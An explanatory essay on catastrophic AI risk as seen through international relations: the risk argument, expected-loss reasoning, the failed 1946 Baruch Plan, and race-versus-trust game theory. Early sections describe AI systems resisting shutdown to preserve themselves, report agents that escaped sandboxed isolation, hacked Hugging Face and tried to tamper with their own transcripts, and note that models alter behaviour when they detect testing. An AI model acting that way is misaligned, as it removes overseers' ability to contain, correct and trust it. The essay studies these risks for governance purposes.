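# Catastrophic AI Risk and the Study of International Politics and Institutions

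## Two ways of reasoning about AI governance

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, company rules and international agreements through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Two bodies of writing deal with its hardest question, what to do about AI systems far more capable than today's. Computer scientists, philosophers and people at AI companies have written most of the first, which presents the catastrophic-risk argument. They argue that AI could cause harm so large or so irreversible that governments must prevent it, even though nobody knows how probable it is. The second comes from scholars of international politics and public policy, who start with what states, agencies and firms have the motive, authority and capacity to do, an approach that can be called institutional realism.

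The two ways of reasoning meet whenever someone turns a warning into a demand that governments stop, slow down, inspect, deter, or win. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to arrive gradually and safely, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A day later, *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP article published by Geo News, noted that such warnings had raised doubts about whether governments were moving fast enough. Governments must also be able and willing to meet such demands.

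### The catastrophic-risk argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that very capable AI may come soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many now expect AGI within a decade.

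A possible reason for haste is that AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a loop in which better systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of that workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds its pace at 1, and accelerates above 1. The estimates cited in the paper run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain. Chan and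 colleagues call the data limited and the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back the loop.

The next claim is that such systems could do enormous harm, through misuse or through escape from human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes. For misuse, it cites an experiment in which researchers took a system for designing medicines and used it to design harmful chemicals instead. The system produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. The argument about escape starts from the difficulty people have in specifying exactly what they want, which means a system may pursue a goal they did not intend. Nearly any goal also gives a system reason to gather resources and preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if it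 no longer exists. So when its operators notice a problem and try to switch it off or change its goals, it may resist, even without malice, and if by then it is much cleverer than they are, it will probably succeed. A situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions is usually called loss of control.

Some of this is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work on a cybersecurity test in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The episode is good evidence that AI agents can escape containment and act together outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence that a system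 would seek lasting power over people.

The harm could also be irreversible. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that if AI took over the main decisions of an economy, people could not take them back, because machines' abilities grow so much faster than humans'. The result might be extinction or a permanent loss of power. Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. But the differences between them matter for policy, because governments that survive a disaster can learn from it, even if it kills a million people.

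Societies usually manage danger by learning from accidents, which fails if the harm is irreversible. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which set the terms for much of the later debate, traces human attitudes to risk to this kind of trial and error, with disasters such as plagues that always left survivors. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the designers of a sufficiently powerful AI must get its goals right on the first critical attempt. Some therefore want societies to act before the harm occurs, but their proposals vary widely. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in, whereas the more than 1,000 signatories whose appeal appears in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* want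 a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold.

The step about trial and error is probably the most contestable. If small, survivable failures come first and resemble the large one, people can learn from them, and the Hugging Face break-in looks like such a failure. But Rendall and colleagues observe that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. Experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI in time.

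### A small probability times a very large loss

The expected-loss calculation behind "even at uncertain probability" predates concern about AI. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, gives the simplest version. The loss *L* is the value of one life multiplied by the number of people alive. At $5 million a life, a standard figure among economists, and 6 billion people, *L* is $30 quadrillion. The expected loss is *L* multiplied by the probability *p* that the accelerator destroys the planet.

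Suppose *p* is 1%. The expected loss is then 300 trillion dollars. Suppose further that a safety programme would bring the chance down from 1% to 0.9%:

0.001 × 30 quadrillion dollars = 30 trillion dollars

By this calculation, the programme would be worth funding at any cost below 30 trillion, although it would make no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000. Even a one-in-a-million chance carries an expected loss of 30 billion. The calculation may understate the value of reducing the risk, since most people will pay more to avoid a gamble than its average cost. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises this objection to counting expected deaths. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result with a fuller economic model, which weighs the risk against the growth that AI might bring. A planner acting for all humankind would pay large sums to reduce even a small risk of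 extinction, and might prefer to do without AI if the risk cannot fall to zero. The gamble could become worth taking only if the benefits of abundance grew without limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

A finance ministry official who received the figure of 30 trillion could most easily dispute the value it places on a life. Richard Posner, an American judge who studied the accelerator case, valued a life at 50,000 dollars because the risk was so small. *The Black Hole Case* rejects that adjustment because a life does not lose value when the threat to it is improbable. Whether or not the adjustment is justified, it divides the answer by a hundred.

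The probability is even harder to estimate, because there is no run of past cases to draw on. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites this lack as a reason to consider forecasts more than about five years out almost useless for policy. The same essay gives the base rate of human extinction as zero. This is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to record any other figure, but it leaves the official with a number that no data can correct. No auditor could establish that the programme had reduced the chance from 1% to 0.9%. Short time horizons are another obstacle. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and that risk assessments rarely give any weight to future generations.

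Even a government that counted only its own citizens, say 5% of the world's people, would value the programme at 1.5 trillion dollars. The main obstacle is that the programme may not reduce the risk at all if a rival carries on. An official who fears domination by a rival can also use the formula to argue for racing, by entering domination as the enormous loss and attaching a small probability to it.

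One version of the argument does not need the multiplication. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is already a credible near-term risk, and that credible risks of this size warrant urgent investigation and precaution. An official could accept this without putting a price on anyone's life. However, it does not help decide how much precaution to take or who should take it.

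### What scholars of institutions study

International relations, the academic study of politics between states, has several schools, and each would look at a different part of that official's problem.

The realist school begins with anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. A government that discovers cheating on an arms treaty has no court with police to turn to, as a firm cheated by a supplier would, so its leaders put security and power first. One result is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, if one country builds an AI system to find flaws in the software of its own power grid, the system would find flaws in a neighbour's grid just as well. The neighbour's officials cannot tell which use the builders intend, so they build one too,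 and the first government takes this as proof of hostility. Realists also stress relative gains. Even if an agreement to slow AI research would make both countries safer, the country that is behind might refuse it because it would preserve its rival's lead.

Institutionalists accept much of this but are more hopeful about agreements. They usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. But governments deal with each other repeatedly, and one that cheats this year may find no partners next year. International bodies can monitor compliance, so honest parties don't have to rely on trust. These bodies also make it easier to link issues, so a state that broke a promise about training large AI models might face higher tariffs on its exports.

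Constructivists argue that shared ideas determine who counts as an enemy and what counts as a danger. American officials, for example, worry about North Korea's small number of warheads but hardly at all about Britain's much larger stock. In AI policy, *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes people who warn of extinction, people who see AI as a leap for civilisation that regulation would hold back, and critics who care most about present harms such as surveillance and bias. It traces how such narratives shape agendas, funding and rules.

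Securitisation belongs to this way of thinking. The term comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, and refers to the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. The threat may be real. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a scholar of existential threats, presents securitisation as a move that may be necessary to get governments to cooperate but is dangerous because it takes an issue out of normal politics. The political scientist Joe Burton is more suspicious in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*. He thinks that talk of AI as an existential threat serves political and commercial purposes, including funding for military AI. Evidence for effects of this kind is thin. Swoboda and colleagues found no support for a related claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. They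 think the success of ChatGPT better explains both the investment and the alarm.

Securitisation can explain how AI reached the top of the agenda, but it explains much less about what officials do afterwards. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) addresses this gap for the United States, the European Union and China, where similar language about threats has led to quite different practice. Policy studies, the study of how governments make decisions and carry them out, is mostly about this later stage. If a law orders AI companies to report dangerous incidents, for example, an office has to write the form and hire people who can understand the answers, and the companies would gladly hire those people away. In a busy week the office will follow up some reports and set others aside. It also has a budget to defend and every reason to avoid blame. It can lose staff for reasons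 unrelated to AI. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss the US government's probationary employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI, according to Rendall and colleagues.

Institutional realism therefore differs from the realist school, despite its name. A scholar of the realist school may treat a state as a single actor that seeks power, and would expect the United States to keep its best computer chips from China. But the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. An institutional realist would want to know which offices and firms wanted the change, and who had the authority to make it. The answer might support the realist school or contradict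 it.

### The charge and the counter-charge

Scholars of institutions object that writers on catastrophic risk conclude that somebody must act but often name nobody who can. This objection stands even if every step of the catastrophic-risk argument is correct. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls for making the reduction of extinction risk "a global priority", but no institution sets global priorities. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model does not exist either. The people who signed the appeal for a ban on superintelligence would lift it once there is "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", as The Decoder quotes them. These conditions leave open which scientists and which country's public would count. Scholars of "existential security", the framework that Lewis-Jones (2025) adopts in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential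 security*, regard humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival. Most people would agree, but humanity cannot sign a treaty, pay an inspector or punish violations.

When these writers name an actor, it is usually a country, which they tend to treat as a single decision-maker. Rendall and colleagues find this in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States should build a lead in AI and then use part of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that an American government with such a lead would care about a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Yet they too end by appealing to "the superpowers" to work together.

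Part of the charge is unfair. Growiec and Prettner describe their study as normative; it puts a value on avoiding the risk and leaves the question of who pays to others. The statement had to be short enough for company executives, academics and politicians all to sign, so it could not be expected to assign duties to agencies. Chan and colleagues make specific proposals, such as that companies report to governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI systems carry out. Even so, they address "policymakers", a word that covers both heads of government and junior officials.

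In *International cooperation against existential risks* (2021), Jenny Xiao, then a doctoral student in international relations at Columbia University, made the reverse complaint, that her own field had paid too little attention to pandemics, climate change and AI as threats to human survival. She argued that its scholars take the national interest for granted and define it narrowly as short-term security and economic advantage. Robert Jervis's famous thesis about nuclear weapons is an example. He held that they make war unwinnable because of the damage it would do to the states that fight it, and he did not count the harm to the rest of humanity. In a talk, Xiao suggested seeing cooperation against global catastrophic risks as a choice between two moral obligations, one to the nation and one to humanity. In *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (E-International Relations,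 2022), Brian Wong, a doctoral candidate in politics at Oxford, wrote that the people who study existential risk and the people who study international relations were still "fundamentally disjointed".

The gap has since narrowed only slightly. Rendall and colleagues report that international-relations scholars who write about AI have dealt overwhelmingly with narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and they call any analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete". The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable.

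Both charges can be true, since one concerns who is able to act and the other concerns what scholars have counted as being at stake. It is less clear that the national interest itself is to blame for the neglect. A catastrophe that destroyed every state would destroy a leader's own, so a leader who believed the danger was real would want to prevent it even without caring about the rest of humanity. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think governments have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. If so, what leaders believe about the risk may matter more than how far their moral concern extends.

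### Five questions to put to a proposal

A proposal for governing AI can fail in ways its drafters never considered, and asking five questions reveals most of them. The relevance of each question varies by proposal. A domestic law, for example, may not need to address rival states.

1. Who must act, and what do they gain by it? The answer should be a president, a legislature, an agency or a company, with a reason to act that would hold even for someone unmoved by the fate of the species.

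2. Can rivals see whether the others comply? AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and much of the evidence about what a company's systems do sits inside the company.

3. What happens to a violator? Someone has to impose the penalty, and has to be willing to bear the cost of imposing it.

4. Which domestic bodies must approve the measure and carry it out? A head of government can promise an inspection scheme that the legislature will not fund and no agency has the staff to run.

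5. What evidence would change the actors' estimate of the risk? Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion can read the same incident in opposite ways.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a reason to negotiate before the question about evidence is settled, which is that by the time the uncertainty clears, governments may have neither the time nor the goodwill left for an agreement. But a government that acts now still needs a way to find out whether it was right, and the companies currently hold most of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover the companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. To estimate *r* properly, for example, outsiders would need to know how each company divides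 its research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

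## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War is the closest precedent for asking rival states to give up a technology because it endangers everyone. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was building its own. For a few years both governments discussed handing the technology, or at least its dangerous parts, to an international body. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a rare moment when influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. There are several good explanations of why the United States kept its monopoly, and they have different implications for AI.

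### Three plans

Physicists proposed international control of atomic energy before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. The idea quickly gained acceptance after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and a month later the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to decide what the United States should propose there. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, drafted most of the committee's report, which appeared in March 1946.

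The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would not work. Inspectors at a national uranium plant would have to guess what its operators intended, whereas if national plants were banned, finding one would be proof of a violation. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every uranium mine and refinery and carry out all activities that could lead to a bomb, including weapons research. Its plants would be spread across many countries so that no country would have a large head start in building bombs if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs last. As the Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan, enforcement depended on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

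The plan also assumed that outsiders could easily tell the military use of atomic energy from its civilian use, a property called distinguishability. Nations would still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for explosives. The report conceded that a country could remove the additive with a large industrial effort, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. They were right, since denaturing does not make fuel safe in the way the planners hoped.

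President Truman picked Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives would accept, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan considerably. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could block its own punishment. His version also returned most mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones, the first step. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

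Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. A treaty would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Violations would be crimes against humanity, but each country would punish them under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The Soviet abstention effectively ended the plan, because nobody could control Soviet uranium without Soviet consent. Negotiations continued until 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

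### Why the talks failed

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two cards to bargain with, American ignorance of their progress and of their raw materials. The United States was asking them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could be confident about what the Soviets were building.

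A promise to disarm later could not repair either plan, because no court would enforce it and the side that had already gained its advantage would have less reason to keep it. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage. Inspection made the problem worse. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. The Soviet worry was reasonable, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A survey of Soviet sites would also have helped American planners, who knew so little about them that they had immense difficulty choosing targets.

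Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which probably mattered little. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the voting rules were.

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union over Poland, Romania, Iran and Turkey is a better supported explanation for the failure of the talks than Soviet espionage. By the middle of 1946 Truman had decided that concessions could not moderate Soviet policy, and in 1947 Oppenheimer himself asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. Historians disagree about how far the spying affected American policy. After news of a spy ring broke in February 1946, public support for sharing atomic information fell, and Truman stopped backing civilian control of atomic energy at home. But the Acheson-Lilienthal report came out the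 following month and Baruch presented the American proposal in June, so the scandal did not stop the United States from making an offer.

Domestic politics in Washington made the American offer worse. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had left sceptical members of Congress out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined it. Scientists who might have examined the plan for international control were busy lobbying over who would run atomic energy at home. Secrecy did more damage. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, and at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated about four years in 1944, which was much closer to the truth, but secrecy rules kept them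 from contesting his view. Officials who expected a monopoly lasting into the 1960s had little reason to make concessions for an agreement in 1946.

The commitment problem would have remained even if Acheson had presented the original report in place of Baruch's plan. The United States would still have given up its bombs last, and the report set no date for it to stop making them. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement.

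The hardest explanation to test is that neither side sincerely wanted an agreement. Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal, which would leave the United States ahead, to one that required real compromise. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt", which fits Oppenheimer and his colleagues better than it fits Baruch. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself fully in August 1945 to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

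If Gromyko was right, no order of steps would have worked, and the other explanations matter little. But he recalled this much later, and historians have studied the Soviet side far less than the American. Insincerity also partly results from the commitment problem, since a leader who thinks nothing can bind the rival has no reason to bargain in good faith. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They look for agreement only in histories very different from the real one, such as one where Stalin died in 1945 or the two powers were equally strong. The order of steps is probably the most useful explanation for anyone drafting an agreement today, because it would have been an obstacle even with different leaders.

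Zaidi and Dafoe also draw lessons about how such a proposal comes to be taken seriously. Truman and Baruch, who thought in terms of national power, gave international control official standing, and both dropped it quickly. Scientists had influence while Oppenheimer was explaining physics to the committee, but very little once Truman chose Baruch without involving them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for support from officials near retirement. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, pressed for international control just as he was leaving office, and Byrnes set up the committee after his standing had fallen. Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, however, and officials who are about to leave cannot defend a policy once they are gone.

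### Humanity against the nation

Leaders in 1946 had been warned that atomic weapons endangered everyone. Nathan Sears, in his work on existential threats, used the idea of securitisation to try to explain why such warnings so rarely determine what great powers do. Hobson (2023) writes in *Existential security* that other writers on existential risk tend to leave "security" unexplained or treat it as an obvious good, whereas Sears used a theory of it. In that theory, people can present a danger as a threat to the existence of one nation or of all humanity. Macrosecuritisation is securitisation on a scale larger than one country, and it fails when the great powers keep treating the danger as a matter of national security.

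In 1946, the danger could be seen either as the bomb's threat to humanity, which called for international control, or as the Soviet Union's threat to America, which called for more bombs. Groves allowed for either remedy, telling Congress that without an enforceable ban on atomic weapons "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Washington adopted the second view, and Moscow came to see the United States in the same way.

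The claim that leaders failed to accept the threat describes the outcome well, but it can become circular as an explanation if the only evidence for it is that they failed to agree. Stalin may have understood the danger and wanted a bomb anyway. In the leaders' defence, seven bombs could not have ended civilisation, and the threat to humanity lay in arsenals that did not exist yet.

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears. His summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes two mechanisms of lock-in. One is the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change course but do not agree that it is dangerous. By the time they agree, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to remove.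 Truman was only half persuaded of the threat in 1945, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, and military plans and alliances relied on them.

Rendall's other mechanism is the "tragedy of the uncommons", the tendency to neglect rare disasters even when they would be enormous. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent but far worse if it comes. Each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk to the next, which then faces the same choice. Surveys are consistent with this neglect. Many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war was quite likely to kill them, yet most did not list it among their country's main problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

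Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, reaches a similar view of timing from a theory of self-interested states. He argues that uncertainty combined with unequal capabilities blocks serious cooperation on a new technology. This obstacle shrinks with time, but lock-in then limits what states can still agree on. If Rabitz and Rendall are both right, the best moment for an agreement comes after the early uncertainty eases and before lock-in sets in, though nobody can be sure that such a moment will occur.

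### Would only a world government do?

Rendall thinks that if states rely on nuclear deterrence forever, it will eventually fail. The arithmetic is simple. If the chance of catastrophe in each period is *p*, and *p* never changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, apply this to an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse at one in six this century:

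1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

Disaster is therefore likely over a thousand years. This result depends on *p* staying constant, so some scholars look for a change that would permanently lower *p*.

For them the change is an end to anarchy. They argue that as long as anarchy lasts, each state will keep the most powerful weapons it can get. In 1947 the American writer James Burnham predicted either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly of atomic weapons. Lewis-Jones cites the historian Campbell Craig's finding that Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two leading realist thinkers, came to see some form of world government as the answer to the bomb, and lists Craig among the scholars who offer such solutions today. The political scientist Daniel Deudney also wants to end anarchy, but he rejects a central world state because it would gather the means of destruction in one place.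 He proposes a federal arrangement in which any use of such weapons would require the agreement of several separate authorities.

Jebari and Adler argue that the main theories of international relations predict something like a "world system of governance" within a century or two. They draw on Burnham and Deudney for realism, and on Alexander Wendt for constructivism, who argues that states seek recognition as equals as well as safety, and that only a world state could make that recognition secure. They also include liberalism, which emphasizes trade and national and international institutions. They argue that such a system would reduce the risk from AI by ending the security competition that drives arms races and by letting the world tax or sanction countries that refused to cooperate.

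The argument depends heavily on which theorists it draws on. Jebari and Adler note that early realists rejected a world state, and most realists since have expected anarchy to last. They also define a world system of governance partly as institutions that significantly reduce the risk of war between states, so it is hardly surprising that having one would reduce the risks that come from war. Timing is a more practical problem, since Wendt guessed about 200 years, which is too long to help someone who fears superintelligence within a decade or two.

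A world authority would also be hard to establish. It has to begin with the existing distribution of power, so the weaker side has the same reason to refuse it as the Soviets had to refuse the Baruch Plan. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation in 1946 expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". States have managed to reduce nuclear danger without a world authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the spread of nuclear weapons, although it left the largest arsenals in place. Lewis-Jones, who wants nuclear weapons abolished, proposes "common security" among the great powers, meaning security with rivals rather than against them, and accepts that it will succeed only if states see it as serving their own national security.

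### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies, and the fact that each has peaceful and military uses. Critics reply that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. Hatz answers that even if the two technologies are not closely alike, the comparison can still supply concepts, warn against particular mistakes, and open radical proposals to discussion.

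The warning about the order of steps probably applies best to AI. A RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will seem just as unfair to its rivals. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which favors limits on AI, argues instead that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. It calls the surrender of such power in arms control "largely symbolic". The record of 1946 doesn't support that description, because the Soviets stood to lose the secrecy that protected their facilities from attack and the Americans stood to lose their bombs.

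International control may be easier to negotiate for AI than it was for atomic energy in one respect, because the United States and China both have advanced systems and neither would be asking the other to give up a technology it had yet to build. Rough equality was one condition under which Zaidi and Dafoe thought a symmetric bargain might have been easier to find in the 1940s.

Most of the other differences make AI harder:

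- Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI and would probably carry on whatever governments did.
- In 1946 atomic energy had little proven economic value and existed in only a few places. AI already earns money around the world.
- Everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The danger of losing control of an AI system is more theoretical, and experts dispute it.
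- Nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

AI's closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip, a physical object that few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a finished AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. Several of the works Hatz reviews still recommend controlling chips, and in one of them Mauricio Baker argues that this could make checking an AI treaty about as difficult as nuclear verification has been. Hatz also reports that Ord rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet agents got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Ord argues that key AI ideas would leak too, and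 that rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for safety work.

Rendall is more tentative about whether lock-in applies to AI. The bomb poses what Nick Bostrom calls a state risk, which accumulates as long as the weapons exist. Many people see superintelligence as a transition risk, which ends once somebody builds a system with the right goals. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall doubts the risk would end there, because making AI safe may be a long and messy process and a solution might not last. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting superintelligence development, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung but the top one brings five times as much money, the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The risk of any single step may look small, and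 a climber who cares mostly about the near future will be tempted to take it.

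## A race between two states, worked through as a game

A government that fears the next step in AI may take it anyway because it expects that a rival will otherwise take it first. The usual way to check this reasoning is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst lists what each side can do, assigns each side a payoff (a number for how much it values an outcome) for every possible outcome, and looks for an outcome where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, is stable but can be bad for everybody.

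### Why people call the race a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a bad equilibrium. Two mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND devised it in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Its name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately and each is tempted to betray the other.

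The race to superintelligence seems to be a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, the United States can win by racing, and if China races, the United States has to race to avoid losing. Racing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to China. Both therefore race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example of this reasoning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Responding to the 2025 appeal for a ban on superintelligence, the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. It concluded that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it is an argument only against stopping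 alone. For the race to be a prisoner's dilemma, a state must also prefer to race when it knows that its rival has stopped.

### The argument that it is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rational state would not race to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

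A system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the state that built it, so a government that lost control of it would lose what it was racing to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first assumption also makes loss of control more likely. A lead can be decisive only if progress is very fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up, steal the work or attack before the leader finished. But fast progress leaves little time to learn how to control each new system, and methods that worked on the last one may fail on the next. A race makes this worse by drawing money and people away from safety research. Katzke and Futerman add that a race could start a war, and that the few people in control of a winning system could overthrow the democracy that funded it.

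On this view, each state prefers mutual restraint even to winning alone, but would still race if it thought the other was racing. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. It has two equilibria: both states pause, or both race. The difficulty is making each state confident enough in the other to pause. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could do this, since no realistic promise would outweigh a state's fear for its survival. They rely instead on verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

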